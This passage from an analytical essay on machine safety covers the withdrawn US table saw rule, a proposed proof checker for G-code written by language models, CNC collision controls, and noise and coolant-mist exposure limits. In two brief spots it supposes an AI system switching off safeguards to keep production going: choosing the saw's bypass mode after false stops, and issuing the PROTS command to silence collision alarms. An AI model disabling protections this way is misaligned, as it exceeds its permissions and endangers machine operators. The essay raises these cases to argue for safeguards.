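The speed has weaker support, because no standard data existed on how fast hands move in these accidents. SawStop analysed more than 1,300 incidents and calculated speeds of 0.09 to 0.37 metres a second. UL considered SawStop's data, other literature and its own experiments, and estimated 1 metre a second for a typical accident. The Commission's staff adopted UL's figure but described it as high, since it was more than twice SawStop's maximum. If UL's estimate is right, hands move faster than the test speed in many accidents. SawStop also had a commercial interest in the result, because its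 founders had petitioned for the rule in 2003.

The 2017 version specified the probe's speed towards the centre of the blade, while the 2023 version specifies its speed along the table. This makes the newer test slightly easier to pass. According to the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, a probe moving along the table at 1 metre a second approaches the centre of a typical blade at just under 0.9 metres a second.

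In their own tests, the staff used a block of conductive rubber wired to a circuit that imitates the electrical properties of a body. In 11 runs on each saw, the SawStop cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep and the Bosch cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres deep.

### Injuries and costs

| | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|
| Blade injuries treated in emergency departments, 2017 | 26,500 |
| Amputations among these | 2,800 |
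| All medically treated blade injuries, 2017 | 49,176 |
| Total cost of these injuries | $3.97 billion |
| Annual cost of the rule | $208 million to $401 million |
| Annual net benefit of the rule | $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion |

Amputations made up about 9 percent of the medically treated injuries but 55 percent of their cost. Pain and suffering, which the Commission valued using jury awards, accounted for 69 percent of the cost.

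The Commission's estimate of the net benefit is somewhat too high. The Commission assumed the technology would prevent 90 percent of the injury costs, but it calculated the range as if the technology prevented all of them. At 90 percent, the range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, so the rule's estimated benefits still exceed its costs.

The Commission found no significant decline in injuries up to 2021, even though a voluntary standard has required an improved blade guard since 2010. Manufacturers argued that better guards were already solving the problem. In about 89 percent of blade injuries in 2017, the guard was not in use. Users have to remove it for certain cuts, and some simply leave it off.

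### Objections and replies

Most of the 437 public comments on the 2017 proposal opposed it. Many woodworkers wanted to decide for themselves whether the protection was worth the price. The Commission expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to at least $400, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent. *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, the US government's advocate for small businesses, warned that most or all small manufacturers would leave the market. The Commission accepted that some would, but considered the benefits much larger than the costs.

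Patents made the cost harder to predict. SawStop had filed more than 100 patent applications, and in 2017 a US trade agency banned imports of the Bosch saw for infringing two of its patents. Commenters therefore expected the rule to create a monopoly. The Commission replied that the rule prescribed a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. It also proposed a three-year delay so that companies could develop alternatives or negotiate licences. But it had conceded in 2017 that any system that senses the body and reacts might infringe a SawStop patent.

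False stops are expensive because the brake destroys itself. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* puts a new blade at $60 to $80 and a cartridge at $95 or more. Some commenters predicted that users would disable the device to avoid false stops. The Commission thought most users would have little reason to do so, because the device should not interfere with normal use.

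SawStop estimated from cartridge sales that each saw's brake activates about once every nine years. The Commission's injury estimate, spread across the 8.2 million table saws in use, comes to one medically treated blade injury per 167 years of a saw's use, so the brakes activate more than 18 times as often as these injuries occur. False stops could well explain much of the difference, although some activations must be light touches that would never have needed a doctor, and SawStop owners may use their saws more than average. False stops would also weaken the evidence from SawStop's record of more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury, since they happen when no hand has touched the blade.

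The Power Tool Institute also wanted tests at higher approach speeds, where injuries are worse. The Commission called these tests redundant because its staff had found that the depth of cut increases linearly with speed. Results at higher speeds are therefore predictable, but the injuries can still be serious. If depth is roughly proportional to speed, a saw that cuts 2.8 millimetres at 1 metre a second reaches the limit at 1.25 metres a second and cuts more than 8 millimetres at 3. The Commission acknowledged that someone whose hand was moving very fast might still need surgery, though the brake could turn an amputation into an injury that surgeons can repair.

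### The withdrawal in 2025

UL had twice tried to add a similar test to its voluntary standard, with a limit of 4 millimetres. The proposals failed by 14 votes to 7 in 2015 and by 12 to 5 in 2016.

The Commission, under new leadership, dropped its own proposal in August 2025. In CPSC's announcement, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman objected to rules that reduce consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". He may have meant SawStop, since CPSC records that the German company Tooltechnic Systems acquired it in 2017. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*.

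The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025. The Federal Register (2025) notice states that any future action would require a new proposal. The 3.5-millimetre limit therefore never became law, although manufacturers can still use a test procedure that UL published in 2017.

### Wet wood, gloves and thrown wood

Wet wood and aluminium can conduct enough electricity to trigger the brake, so the saws have a bypass mode that turns the protection off. The mode ends once the user switches off the saw and the blade has stopped, so nobody can leave it on by accident for the next job. But a user can choose it when it isn't necessary. If software could select it, an AI system instructed to keep production running would have a reason to do so after every false stop.

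The blade can catch a glove and pull the hand in. The edge of a 10-inch blade at 4,000 revolutions a minute moves at about 53 metres a second. Dry fabric also insulates, so the signal may not change until the teeth have cut through the glove. By then the hand may be moving much faster than the test probe.

The brake doesn't prevent kickback, in which the blade grips the wood and throws it back at the user. It helps if kickback pulls the user's hand into the blade, which is how some of the worst accidents happen. But if the wood hits someone in the chest, the signal doesn't change, because nobody has touched the blade. About 8 percent of table saw injuries in 2015 apparently involved no contact with the blade, and thrown wood was one of the causes.

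Even when they work correctly, the SawStop and Bosch systems react only after the blade has touched the person. The Felder Group sells a saw that uses an electric field around the blade to detect a hand as it approaches. Two electromagnets hold the blade in place. When the system reverses the polarity of the magnets, they repel each other and push the blade below the table within milliseconds. Felder offers this only on its most expensive sliding saw, which costs more than $25,000.

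### The same principle on a milling machine

SawStop's detection would not work on a mill during a cut. On a table saw, a metal workpiece carries the signal into anyone holding it, so the brake activates as soon as the metal touches the blade. On a mill, the cutter and workpiece both conduct and are connected to a large metal frame, which would affect the signal far more than a finger would. Engineers could try to insulate the spindle and the clamp, but coolant and metal chips might bridge the insulation.

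Electrical detection might still help before the cut, while the cutter moves through air with the door open. Any contact is unwanted then, so the controller wouldn't have to distinguish a hand from a clamp. But electrical detection would miss a hand crushed between the table and the clamp, because the hand never touches the cutter.

During the cut, the machine would need a sensor that recognises the hand itself. UL identified visual and thermal detection as alternatives, though chips and coolant could block a camera's view. A field like Felder's would probably also react to the metal workpiece. A CNC router that cuts dry wood would be much easier to equip, because only the cutter conducts electricity.

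Stopping the cutter is at least as hard as detecting the hand. A saw blade is a thin disc, and it makes only a sixth of a turn if it slows evenly from 4,000 revolutions a minute to a stop in 5 milliseconds. The milling spindle in the earlier example takes one second and 50 turns to stop from 6,000 revolutions a minute. Stopping it in 5 milliseconds would require 200 times the braking torque. Jamming a metal block into the cutter might also shatter it while the door is open.

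Pulling the cutter away is no easier. Lifting a 200-kilogram spindle head by 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 milliseconds would take a force of about 115,000 newtons, the weight of nearly 12 tonnes. A false stop could damage the spindle's bearings, so factories would have a much stronger reason to bypass the system than woodworkers do.

The table stops in a shorter distance if it moves slowly. At 5 metres a minute, with a reaction time of 5 milliseconds and the braking assumed earlier, it travels about 2 millimetres before stopping. At 30 metres a minute it travels about 65 millimetres, so the speed limits for work with the door open would still be necessary.

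The spindle in the example takes about 0.32 seconds to stop, even at the open-door speed of 1,900 revolutions a minute. A hand moving at 1 metre a second covers 32 centimetres in that time. The sensor would have to detect the hand at least that far away, so the mill would need a separation distance, like the one for robots, instead of a system that reacts to touch.

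## Proving that a cutting tool touches only the workpiece

SawStop's brake reacts to contact, but a computer can check for unwanted contact before a mill moves, because the G-code program fixes the tool's path in advance. Yeonseok Lee of the South Korean company SLING AI proposes such a check for programs written by a language model in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*. Software divides the workspace into small cells and labels each cell as tool, environment, stock or empty. The environment is the clamps and other objects that the tool must not touch. A collision occurs when the tool and the environment occupy the same cell.

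The labels distinguish ordinary milling from an accident, which a limit on force or damage would not do. The tool may remove as much stock as the program requires but may not touch a clamp, even gently.

The method comes from separation logic, which computer scientists developed to prove that parts of a program don't interfere with each other's data in memory. The formula P * Q is true if the memory can be divided into two parts that share no addresses, one satisfying P and the other Q. Lee replaces memory addresses with cells in space. If P requires the tool to be in a cell and Q requires a clamp to be in the same cell, space can't be divided this way and the proof fails.

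### From the design file to an error message

1. Software reads a design file in STEP, a common format for 3D models, and extracts the shapes of the part, stock and clamps.

2. The language model receives the positions of the stock and clamps, enlarged by a safety margin, which is 2 millimetres in Lee's example. It also receives the machine's travel limits and the tool's size, and then writes the G-code.

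3. A parser, a program that translates code, works out which cells the tool passes through on each move. It places the whole shape of the tool at every point of the path. The cells covered in this way are the swept volume.

4. The parser enlarges the swept volume by the safety margin in every direction. In symbols, V = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin, where ⊕ means adding every position in one set to every position in the other.

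5. A second program, the prover, tests whether V overlaps with forbidden cells.

6. If it does, the software draws the smallest box around the overlap and returns it to the language model. One sample message reports a collision on line 45 between 45 and 55 on X and Y and between −10 and 0 on Z. It tells the model to rewrite lines 40 to 50 and suggests lifting the tool before moving sideways.

The loop ends only when the proof succeeds for the whole program. If a clamp sits on the area to be milled, no correct program exists, so the loop as described would never end.

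### Rules for rapid and cutting moves

Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, sets out the rules for the two basic movement commands.

G00 moves the tool at full travel speed without cutting. Its swept volume must not contain any environment or stock:

V ∩ (environment ∪ stock) = ∅

G01, the straight-line move, may cut. Apart from the cells where the tool starts, its swept volume may contain only stock and empty cells:

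V \ start ⊆ stock ∪ empty

After a cutting move, the prover relabels the stock cells in V as empty so that its workpiece is up to date for the next line.

On some machines, each axis moves at its own speed during a rapid move, so the tool may follow a bent line. Lee therefore treats the whole box between start and target as the path. For a rapid move from X0 Y0 to X100 Y100 at constant height, the box covers the full square. A small clamp at X90 Y10 makes the proof fail, even on a machine that moves diagonally and passes about 57 millimetres from the clamp.

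That caution is sensible, but it contradicts the claim in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* that the feedback is "zero-false-positive". The language model would have to split some harmless moves in two.

### A clamp that somebody moves

Suppose the workspace is a single row of 1-millimetre cells along the X axis. The tool is one cell wide and starts in cell 5. The stock fills cells 15 to 24, and a clamp post fills cells 28 to 33. The program has two lines, and the margin is 2 millimetres.

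| Line | Tool passes through | With margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G00 X12 | 5 to 12 | 3 to 14 | Allowed, because the stock starts at 15 |
| G01 X25 | 12 to 25 | 10 to 27 | Allowed, because the clamp starts at 28 |

The proof succeeds, and the real tool stops 2 millimetres short of the clamp. But somebody may move the clamp towards the stock after the software builds its model.

| Clamp in the model | Real clamp | Proof | On the machine |
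|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 33 | 28 to 33 | Succeeds | 2 mm of clearance |
| 28 to 33 | 26 to 31 | Succeeds | No clearance left |
| 28 to 33 | 25 to 30 | Succeeds | The tool hits the clamp |
| 25 to 30 | 25 to 30 | Fails | The program does not run |

The proof in the third row is logically correct, but it is about a clamp that is no longer there. In the last row, somebody has updated the model, so the prover finds an overlap in cells 25 to 27 and returns that region to the language model.

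The proof is a smaller advance on simulation than Lee suggests. Engineers have to repeat a simulation whenever requirements change, but they also have to repeat the proof if a clamp moves into the tool's path. Some simulators are also exact, such as the one in *MillBill*, which tests points on the part against the exact volume that the cutter sweeps.

Separation logic has an advantage when something changes elsewhere on the table. Under its frame rule, a move that is safe in its own cells stays safe whatever the other cells contain. If somebody moves a second clamp, the software only has to check that the clamp's new position lies outside the cells the program uses.

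Lee also extends the method to machines that share space, which would suit a mill and its loading robot. Only one machine at a time may own the shared cells, and it must leave them empty before the other can enter. But in Lee's example, the prover treats the cells as empty after a machine drops off a workpiece there, although the workpiece should still be in them.

### What the proof assumes

A successful proof shows that certain sets of cells don't overlap. To conclude that the tool will not hit a clamp, we must also assume that the model contains every clamp in its real position, that the tool has the stated size, and that the machine follows the program to within the margin. The parser must also translate the code correctly, which Lee does not prove.

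Extracting the clamps is harder than the proposal implies. The published script reports the centre and radius of cylinders and spheres, but for a flat surface it reports only that the surface is flat. A rectangular clamp has only flat surfaces, so the script would give none of its dimensions. The script also does not distinguish a solid cylinder from a hole.

Rounding can reduce the margin. The parser rounds coordinates down to whole cells, so with 1-millimetre cells a tool position of 20.9 becomes 20 and a tool radius of 5.9 becomes 5. The model then puts the edge of the tool at 25, when it is at 26.8. Smaller cells reduce this error, but the workspace then needs many more of them. A workspace of 600 by 400 by 450 millimetres contains 108 million cells of 1 millimetre or 108 billion of 0.1 millimetres.

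The parser in the companion paper handles only variable assignments, G00 and G01. It would need more rules for arcs, drilling cycles and tool changes. It also treats every coordinate as the tool's real position, so it would probably not detect that the program ChatGPT altered lacks tool length compensation.

None of the four labels represents a person. If the operator's finger is in cell 10 of the example, that cell is still labelled empty and both moves pass the check. Adding a fifth label for people would not solve this, because the software builds its model before the program starts and the finger can enter the cell later.

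The rules also leave out force, heat, vibration and tool breakage. The parser reads the feed rate of a cutting move but never uses it, so a program with ten times the correct feed gets the same proof. The prover doesn't check whether the spindle is turning either, so pushing a stationary cutter into a block of steel would count as an ordinary cut, although it would probably break the cutter.

Still, the prover would protect people to some extent, because preventing collisions removes one cause of flying fragments.

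### How a larger margin forbids useful cuts

The margin has to cover everything that makes the real tool deviate from its programmed path, such as motor delay, a slightly off-centre spindle or a cutter that bends under load. A larger margin covers larger errors, but it also keeps the tool away from stock it needs to cut.

With a margin of 5 millimetres, the tool in the example would have to stop at cell 22, where the enlarged tool reaches cell 27, and would leave the last 2 millimetres of stock uncut. The rapid approach would have to end at cell 9 instead of 12, so the tool would cover another 3 millimetres at the slower cutting speed. The operator could move the clamp further away, but then it might hold the part less firmly.

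According to *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, the software enlarges the clamps before entering them in the prover's model, and the formula for V also enlarges the tool. If a programmer implemented both, a 2-millimetre margin would require 4 millimetres of clearance. The example program would then fail even with the clamp correctly placed.

The margin causes a more serious problem when the prover updates the stock. After a cut, the prover relabels all stock in the enlarged volume as empty, including the 2 millimetres next to the tool that it did not cut. If the tool mills two pockets with a 4-millimetre wall between them, the wall disappears from the model, and the prover would then allow a rapid move through it.

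Relabeling only the cells that the tool itself passes through would correct this, but it would prevent the tool from making a rapid move out of a slot it had just cut, because the enlarged tool would overlap the walls on both sides. The tool would have to leave at cutting speed, or the prover would need a special rule for moves that retrace a cut.

### GLLM and the evidence so far

Lee reports no tests on a machine and no results from running the loop with a language model. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* describes experimental validation as ongoing and a comparison with VERICUT, a commercial simulator, as planned. The only run it shows extracts geometry from a 139-surface test part published by NIST, the US standards institute.

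Lee builds on a generator that does have an evaluation. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into G-code. A language model extracts values such as dimensions, cutting depth and feed rate, and the system asks the user for any that are missing. The model then writes the program.

GLLM checks the generated program for unknown commands, lines after the end of the program, rapid moves during cutting, and sideways moves below a safe height when drilling. It also compares the tool's path with the one the user requested, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. If this distance is too large, GLLM returns the program to the model for another attempt, up to a fixed number of times.

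The comparison uses only X and Y, so it would accept a cut with the right outline at the wrong depth. GLLM also has no model of clamps or stock, a gap Lee wants to fill.

Abdelaal and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models on six tasks: milling a square, a hexagon, an irregular shape, a circle and a pocket with two islands, and drilling a grid of holes. The results are averages of five runs. When the system first organised the request into a fixed list of values, the models succeeded every time on most tasks. Without this step, the two best models succeeded about 80 percent of the time.

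Success meant passing GLLM's own checks, and the evaluation did not include cutting any metal. All four models succeeded less often when they were given extracts from manuals along with an unorganised request. Lee's system would also add information to the prompt, though a short list of clamp positions is probably less distracting than pages from a manual.

Lee expects that the language model "rapidly converges on a safe solution" once it receives the conflicting region. An experiment in *MillBill* suggests that convergence depends heavily on the model. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, wrote its own geometry code and received two rounds of feedback from the simulator. On the 82 parts that received a score, an average of 7.9 percent of the surface was within tolerance, less than the 10.6 percent that the uncut stock would have scored.

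In MillBill, where geometric software computes the coordinates, the same model scored 97.4 percent, and the software scored 97.0 percent without a language model. So it may be better to have conventional software find a path around a clamp than to send the conflict back to a model and ask for new coordinates. MillBill doesn't check for collisions with clamps, so a prover like Lee's would be a useful addition.

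### Collision checks in commercial controls

Machine builders can already buy collision checking that works while the machine runs. Siemens' *SINUMERIK ONE Monitoring and compensating* (2023) describes an optional function that surrounds machine parts, tools and workpieces with simple shapes or triangular meshes. The control repeatedly calculates the distances between these shapes. In automatic operation, it stops the program before a move that would bring two shapes too close together, and in manual operation it stops the movement.

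Siemens states that the function cannot guarantee complete protection. It monitors only modelled objects, and it calculates distances using the axes' target positions instead of their actual positions. If the processor runs out of time, the check stays incomplete and the control displays an alarm, which the machine's manufacturer can suppress. When the function stops the axes, the spindle keeps turning.

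If two shapes are already too close, the operator has to switch off collision protection to move them apart. A program can also switch it off for individual objects with the command PROTS. A checker for AI-written code should reject that command unless a person has approved it, because a model trying to get rid of collision alarms might find that the command stops them.

HEIDENHAIN's *TNC7 User's Manual Setup and Program Run* (2024) describes a practical way to deal with the moved clamp. The operator touches the real vise with a measuring probe at several points, usually from above and from the sides. After each touch, the control shifts its 3D model to match and estimates the remaining error in millimetres. Measuring again after moving the clamp would reveal the 3-millimetre shift in the example. The control can't detect that the model has the wrong shape, for example because somebody has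 fitted larger jaws.

HEIDENHAIN also offers a function that monitors spindle power for signs of a worn or broken tool, which gives the control some information about force. According to an older manual, HEIDENHAIN (2015), the control stops a program at a distance of 5 millimetres, the same margin that left stock uncut in the example.

Siemens now sells a more advanced system, Protect MyMachine/3D Twin. According to Industry Insider's *Comprehensive real-time protection for CNC machine tools thanks to a digital twin* (2026), it uses a virtual model of the machine to protect the real one continuously. Siemens says it covers the current set-up and the workpiece as well as the machine and tools.

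Unlike Lee's proposal, these controls can stop a movement that isn't in any program, such as one caused by an operator pressing the wrong direction key. Lee's prover could find a collision in a program earlier, while the language model can still rewrite the program. A factory could reasonably use both.

### Staying inside a permitted set of states

Control engineers often define safety more broadly, as keeping a machine inside a permitted set of states. A state is a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of each axis, that describes the machine at one moment. The simplest permitted set gives each axis a minimum and maximum position. Lee's rules also define a permitted set, but they restrict only positions.

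Including speed makes the set more useful. Suppose an axis is at distance d from a clamp, must keep a margin m, and can brake at a. If its speed is v, the permitted states are those in which it can still stop in time:

v² ≤ 2a(d − m)

With a margin of 2 millimetres and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the axis may move at up to 10.7 metres a minute when it is 10 millimetres from the clamp. At 3 millimetres, the limit falls to 3.8 metres a minute. Both limits would be lower if the calculation included the controller's reaction time.

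The controller must also be able to keep the axis inside the set. Here, full braking always works, because both sides of the formula fall by the same amount with every millimetre of travel. The controller can allow any command that keeps the axis within the set and brake if a command would take it outside. The same rule applies whether the command comes from a person, a program or an AI system. It requires only that the axis can still stop, whereas Lee's proof relies on the axis stopping where the program tells it to.

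Moving obstacles make this harder, because a permitted state can become forbidden while the machine stands still. Lee cites 2024 work by Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas on planning in changing environments, which aims to ensure that a permitted plan for the next step always exists. Their method relies on predictions with statistical error bounds, so its guarantee holds with a certain probability.

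An operator's hand is such an obstacle, so the controller could include it in the permitted set only if a sensor continuously tracked its distance from the tool.

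## Noise and coolant mist: injury that builds up over years

Restricting a machine to a permitted set of states can keep a cutter away from a clamp, but it can't protect the operator's hearing. Suppose two operators are standing at identical mills making identical cuts, and one has been there for ten minutes and the other for seven hours. The second operator has been exposed to far more noise, but the values in both controllers are the same, so any test of the machine's present state has the same result for both.

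A running total of a worker's noise exposure over the day, called a dose, solves part of the problem, because a computer can compare it with a limit as easily as it compares a speed. But the dose depends on everywhere the worker goes that day. Lung disease from coolant mist raises the same difficulty. Hearing loss and lung disease both count as harm under ISO 12100, because its definition includes damage to health.

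### The noise dose

Engineers measure noise in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 decibels more means about twice the sound energy and 10 decibels more means ten times. Readings in dBA give extra weight to the pitches that people hear best. The dose for a day, in percent, is:

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …)

Each C is the time a worker spends at one noise level, and each T is the longest time the rule permits at that level. A dose of 100 percent uses up the day's allowance. The permitted time in hours at level L is:

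T = 8 / 2^((L − A)/q)

A is the level permitted for eight hours. The exchange rate, q, is the number of decibels that halves the permitted time.

US law sets A at 90 dBA and q at 5 decibels, according to eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, the online text of the federal rule as of June 2026. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research institute, recommends 85 dBA and 3 decibels in its *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998).

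Suppose an operator spends seven hours at 80 dBA and one hour beside a heavy cut at 100 dBA.

| Rule | Permitted time at 80 dBA | Permitted time at 100 dBA | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dBA, 5 decibels (US law) | 32 hours | 2 hours | 72% |
| 90 dBA, 3 decibels (for comparison) | 81 hours | 48 minutes | 135% |
| 85 dBA, 3 decibels (NIOSH) | 25 hours | 15 minutes | 428% |

The day's noise exposure is within the US legal limit but far above the limit NIOSH recommends. Changing only the exchange rate in the legal calculation would put the exposure over the legal limit.

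The legal limit is even more lenient than the table suggests. Its list of permitted times starts at 90 dBA, so only the loud hour counts towards it, for a dose of 50 percent. The quieter hours do count towards a separate action level, set at a dose of 50 percent. This operator exceeds that level, so the employer must offer hearing tests and ear protection.

NIOSH recommended 5 decibels until 1998, when it revised its criteria to 3 decibels, which it considers better supported by the evidence. The smaller figure follows from the hypothesis that equal sound energy does equal damage, however it is spread over time. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for sudden bangs. The US rule sets a separate ceiling of 140 decibels for these, which a controller with a microphone could check from the current reading alone.

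A worker can stay within the legal limit for a whole career and still lose hearing. NIOSH estimates that working for 40 years at 90 dBA impairs the hearing of 25 percent of workers who would otherwise have kept it, compared with 8 percent at 85 dBA. As NIOSH explains, a limit depends on how much hearing loss is acceptable and what share of workers it should protect. Someone has to decide both before a computer can calculate a dose.

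Unlike most injuries on a mill, hearing loss can be measured directly. Under the US rule, workers whose noise exposure is above the action level take a hearing test every year. The employer has to act if either ear has worsened by an average of 10 decibels at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz since the first test. According to NIOSH, this criterion misses a relatively large share of workers whose hearing is getting worse. A yearly test can show that a noise limit is too high, but by then the worker may have lost hearing permanently.

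### Mist from metalworking fluids

Coolants and cutting oils are called metalworking fluids. Mist forms when the fluid meets a hot or fast-spinning tool, according to *Metalworking fluids* (2026), a bulletin from the Oregon insurer SAIF. High-pressure nozzles also produce it, as *The influence of ventilation modes on oil mist particles diffusion* explains.

NIOSH's *Metalworking Fluids* recommends a limit of 0.5 milligrams of mist per cubic metre of air, or 0.4 if the measurement includes only particles small enough to get past the throat. Both figures are averages over a working day of up to ten hours. If an operator spends two hours at 1.2 milligrams per cubic metre and six hours at 0.2, the average is 0.45, which is within the limit for total mist.

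The limit isn't law, and SAIF still listed it as non-regulatory in March 2026. OSHA's *Metalworking Fluids*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, advises employers but creates no legal obligations. *Metalworking Fluid Exposures in Small Machine Shops*, an older survey of 79 US shops, found that 61 had at least one sample above the recommended 0.5 milligrams.

NIOSH acknowledges that some workers have become ill at lower concentrations. *Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis Associated with Environmental Mycobacteria* (Beckett, Kallay and colleagues, 2005) describes a non-smoking machine operator in a car-parts factory where the mist measured 0.42 milligrams. He developed hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an immune reaction that inflames the lungs. Over about two years, his lungs' ability to transfer gas into the blood fell from 67 to 44 percent of the expected value.

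The fluid in his work area had passed the routine test for bacteria, with fewer than 10 organisms per millilitre. That test can't detect mycobacteria, and a special culture then found 160,000 of them per millilitre. So both the mass of mist in the air and the standard bacterial count were poor guides to the danger.

One case can't show how common such illness is. Thompson (2023), in *Submission to the ACGIH TLV® and BEI® Committee*, summarises two larger studies. Oudyk and colleagues surveyed 2,935 workers at a car plant in 2003, with a response rate of 81 percent. Workers in departments with 0.10 to 0.19 milligrams of mist had 40 percent higher odds of frequent wheezing than workers in departments with less than 0.1. The researchers measured the air in each department on a single day, so their exposure figures are rough.

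In 2019, Park combined 13 published studies with four NIOSH investigations and estimated that exposure to 0.1 milligrams over a working lifetime causes lung disease or reduced lung function in 2 to 30 of every 1,000 workers, depending on the outcome. Thompson, an occupational hygienist at a network of clinics in Ontario, argues that NIOSH chose its limit because factories could achieve it, and proposes 0.1 milligrams instead. Oudyk, who works for the same network, reviewed the proposal, though Park's analysis doesn't include Oudyk's data.

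Thompson sent the proposal to ACGIH, an American organisation whose exposure limits many hygienists use. ACGIH (2026) does not list metalworking fluids among the substances it has newly adopted, proposed or put under study. ACGIH has limits for some ingredients, such as ethanolamines, but a hygienist who tests only for ethanolamines may find none in air full of mist from a fluid without them. ACGIH also has a limit for mineral oil, but it excluded metalworking fluids from it because their composition is complex and highly variable, according to Lubes'n'Greases, a trade magazine.

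Cancer takes even longer to appear. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* (Costello, Chen and colleagues, 2020) followed 38,549 car workers and found a higher risk of skin cancer with exposure to straight oils, which contain no water. Many of these exposures predate modern fluids. NIOSH considers the risk lower today but doesn't know whether any remains.

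### What a machine emits and what a person receives

Emission is the noise or mist a machine gives off, and exposure is what reaches a person's ears or lungs. ISO wants manufacturers to measure emissions by standard methods so that buyers can compare machines, but a quiet machine doesn't guarantee low exposure.

Suppose a mill produces 83 dBA at the operator's position, which gives a NIOSH noise dose of 63 percent over eight hours. If the factory adds a second, equally loud mill at the same distance, the level rises to 86 dBA and the dose to 126 percent. Together the mills exceed NIOSH's recommended limit of 100 percent, though either one alone would stay below it. *Numerical Simulation of an Oil Mist Particle Emission and Gas–Oil Separation Device* describes a similar layout in Shanghai, where most machines stand in two parallel rows with aisles for the operators between them.

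A worker's noise dose also depends on where they stand, how long they stay, and whether they wear ear protection. NIOSH advises reducing the protection stated on the label by 25 percent for earmuffs and by 50 or 70 percent for earplugs, because workers get less protection than laboratory tests suggest. Noise outside work, such as from a second job or a motorcycle, adds to the dose, but the mill has no data on it. For the general public, the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended an average of no more than 70 dBA over 24 hours, according to CDC's *Understanding Noise Exposure Limits*.

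NIOSH recommends that people in noisy areas wear a personal dosimeter, a small sound meter. A factory could connect dosimeters to its control system, and an AI scheduler could then move a loud job to another shift before a worker reached 100 percent of the daily noise limit. The scheduler would at least be using each worker's own noise exposure, although an ordinary dosimeter doesn't measure how well an earplug fits.

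Mist is harder to monitor this way. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Association between exposure to metalworking fluid aerosols, occupational noise and chronic kidney*, studied 2,738 workers at three Chinese companies that machine car parts. The researchers attached air pumps to 52 of them for three days and analysed the samples with a NIOSH laboratory method. They estimated everyone else's exposure from job, workshop and past records. Laboratory results that arrive after the shift are too late for the AI to use in deciding whether to stop a spindle, and they may not apply to the next batch of fluid.

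### A faster program with more noise

An AI system that shortens cutting time can increase noise and mist even while the door stays closed and every axis and the spindle stay within their speed limits. The ChatGPT program from Cluj-Napoca increased spindle speeds and feed rates and finished each part 34 percent sooner. There seem to be no measurements of how much noise such a change adds, so the increases below are assumptions.

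If the factory makes the same number of parts, the operator hears the cutting for less time. The shorter time offsets an increase of up to 1.8 decibels under the 3-decibel exchange rate that NIOSH uses, and up to 3 decibels under the 5-decibel rate in US law. If the new program is 2.5 decibels louder, the dose per part therefore rises under the NIOSH method and falls under the legal one. An AI system told to minimise the dose would choose a different program depending on which formula it was given.

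The factory is more likely to use the time it saves to make more parts. If the noise level at the operator's position then rises from 84 to 87 dBA for the whole shift, the NIOSH dose doubles from 79 to 159 percent. The dose under the US rule rises from 44 to 66 percent and passes the action level.

Higher spindle speeds probably also produce more mist. When cycles are shorter on a hand-loaded mill, the operator opens the door more often and an extractor has less time to clear the air before each opening. SAIF warns that operators can breathe in mist while loading and unloading as well as during cutting.

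AI could also reduce exposure. If a robot loads the mill, the operator can spend most of the shift farther away. An AI system could choose a slower cut while someone is nearby, if it has data on noise and people's locations.

Under the US rule, an employer must repeat its noise measurements if a change in production could bring more workers up to the action level. NIOSH recommends repeating them within three months of any change in equipment or processes. Repeating measurements works when an engineer changes a program twice a year, but an AI system may adjust speeds every few minutes. Measuring the noise for each material across the full range of speeds the AI could use, then restricting the AI to combinations of speed and material that keep the operator's expected dose low enough, would be more practical.

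### Do safety standards cover only impacts?

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab on the safety of robots and other physical AI, claim that existing safety standards cover only "immediate harm on impact". They describe the standards' approach to safety as mechanical, aimed at preventing collisions with critical force.

The draft of the new ISO 12100, a general machinery standard, states that exposure to a hazard can cause harm immediately or over time. Designers must consider long-term damage to health and the effects of accumulated exposure, such as permanent hearing loss from prolonged noise and respiratory disease from inhaling toxic substances. They must reduce noise at the source and, if harmful emissions are still too high, add measures such as an enclosure or local extraction.

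According to ISO's list of changes, the committee shortened the clause on emissions, so the 2010 edition must already have had one. US noise law also limits accumulated exposure, whatever kind of machine causes it.

ISO requires designers to consider combinations of hazards. Zhou and colleagues found that workers with high exposure to both mist and noise had 2.7 times the odds of chronic kidney disease. The study can't establish a cause, because it examined people at one point in time and only about 75 of them had the disease. But if the effect is real, a noise limit based on hearing alone would not account for it.

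The claim fits some standards better than others. The distance and force limits for robots that work beside people cover only contact, and Alt and colleagues may have had rules like these in mind. They also qualify the claim in a footnote, saying that standards leave out "most" cases beyond impact.

Their examples of delayed harm are quite different from noise. One is a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. ISO tells designers to allow for children near the machine, but a gentle handover could satisfy every limit on speed, force and emissions. Another is an automated laboratory that makes and releases a hazardous compound. ISO 12100 covers hazardous substances but does not itself set numerical limits for them. The designer also has to foresee which substances the machine might release, which is difficult if an AI system decides what the laboratory makes.

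## Unwanted change and being made worse off: two formal definitions

To cover cases like the robot that hands a knife to a toddler, a machine needs a definition of harm that doesn't rely on a list of known hazards. Computer scientists have proposed two kinds. One defines harm as a change to the world that somebody has told the machine not to make, and the other as leaving a person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

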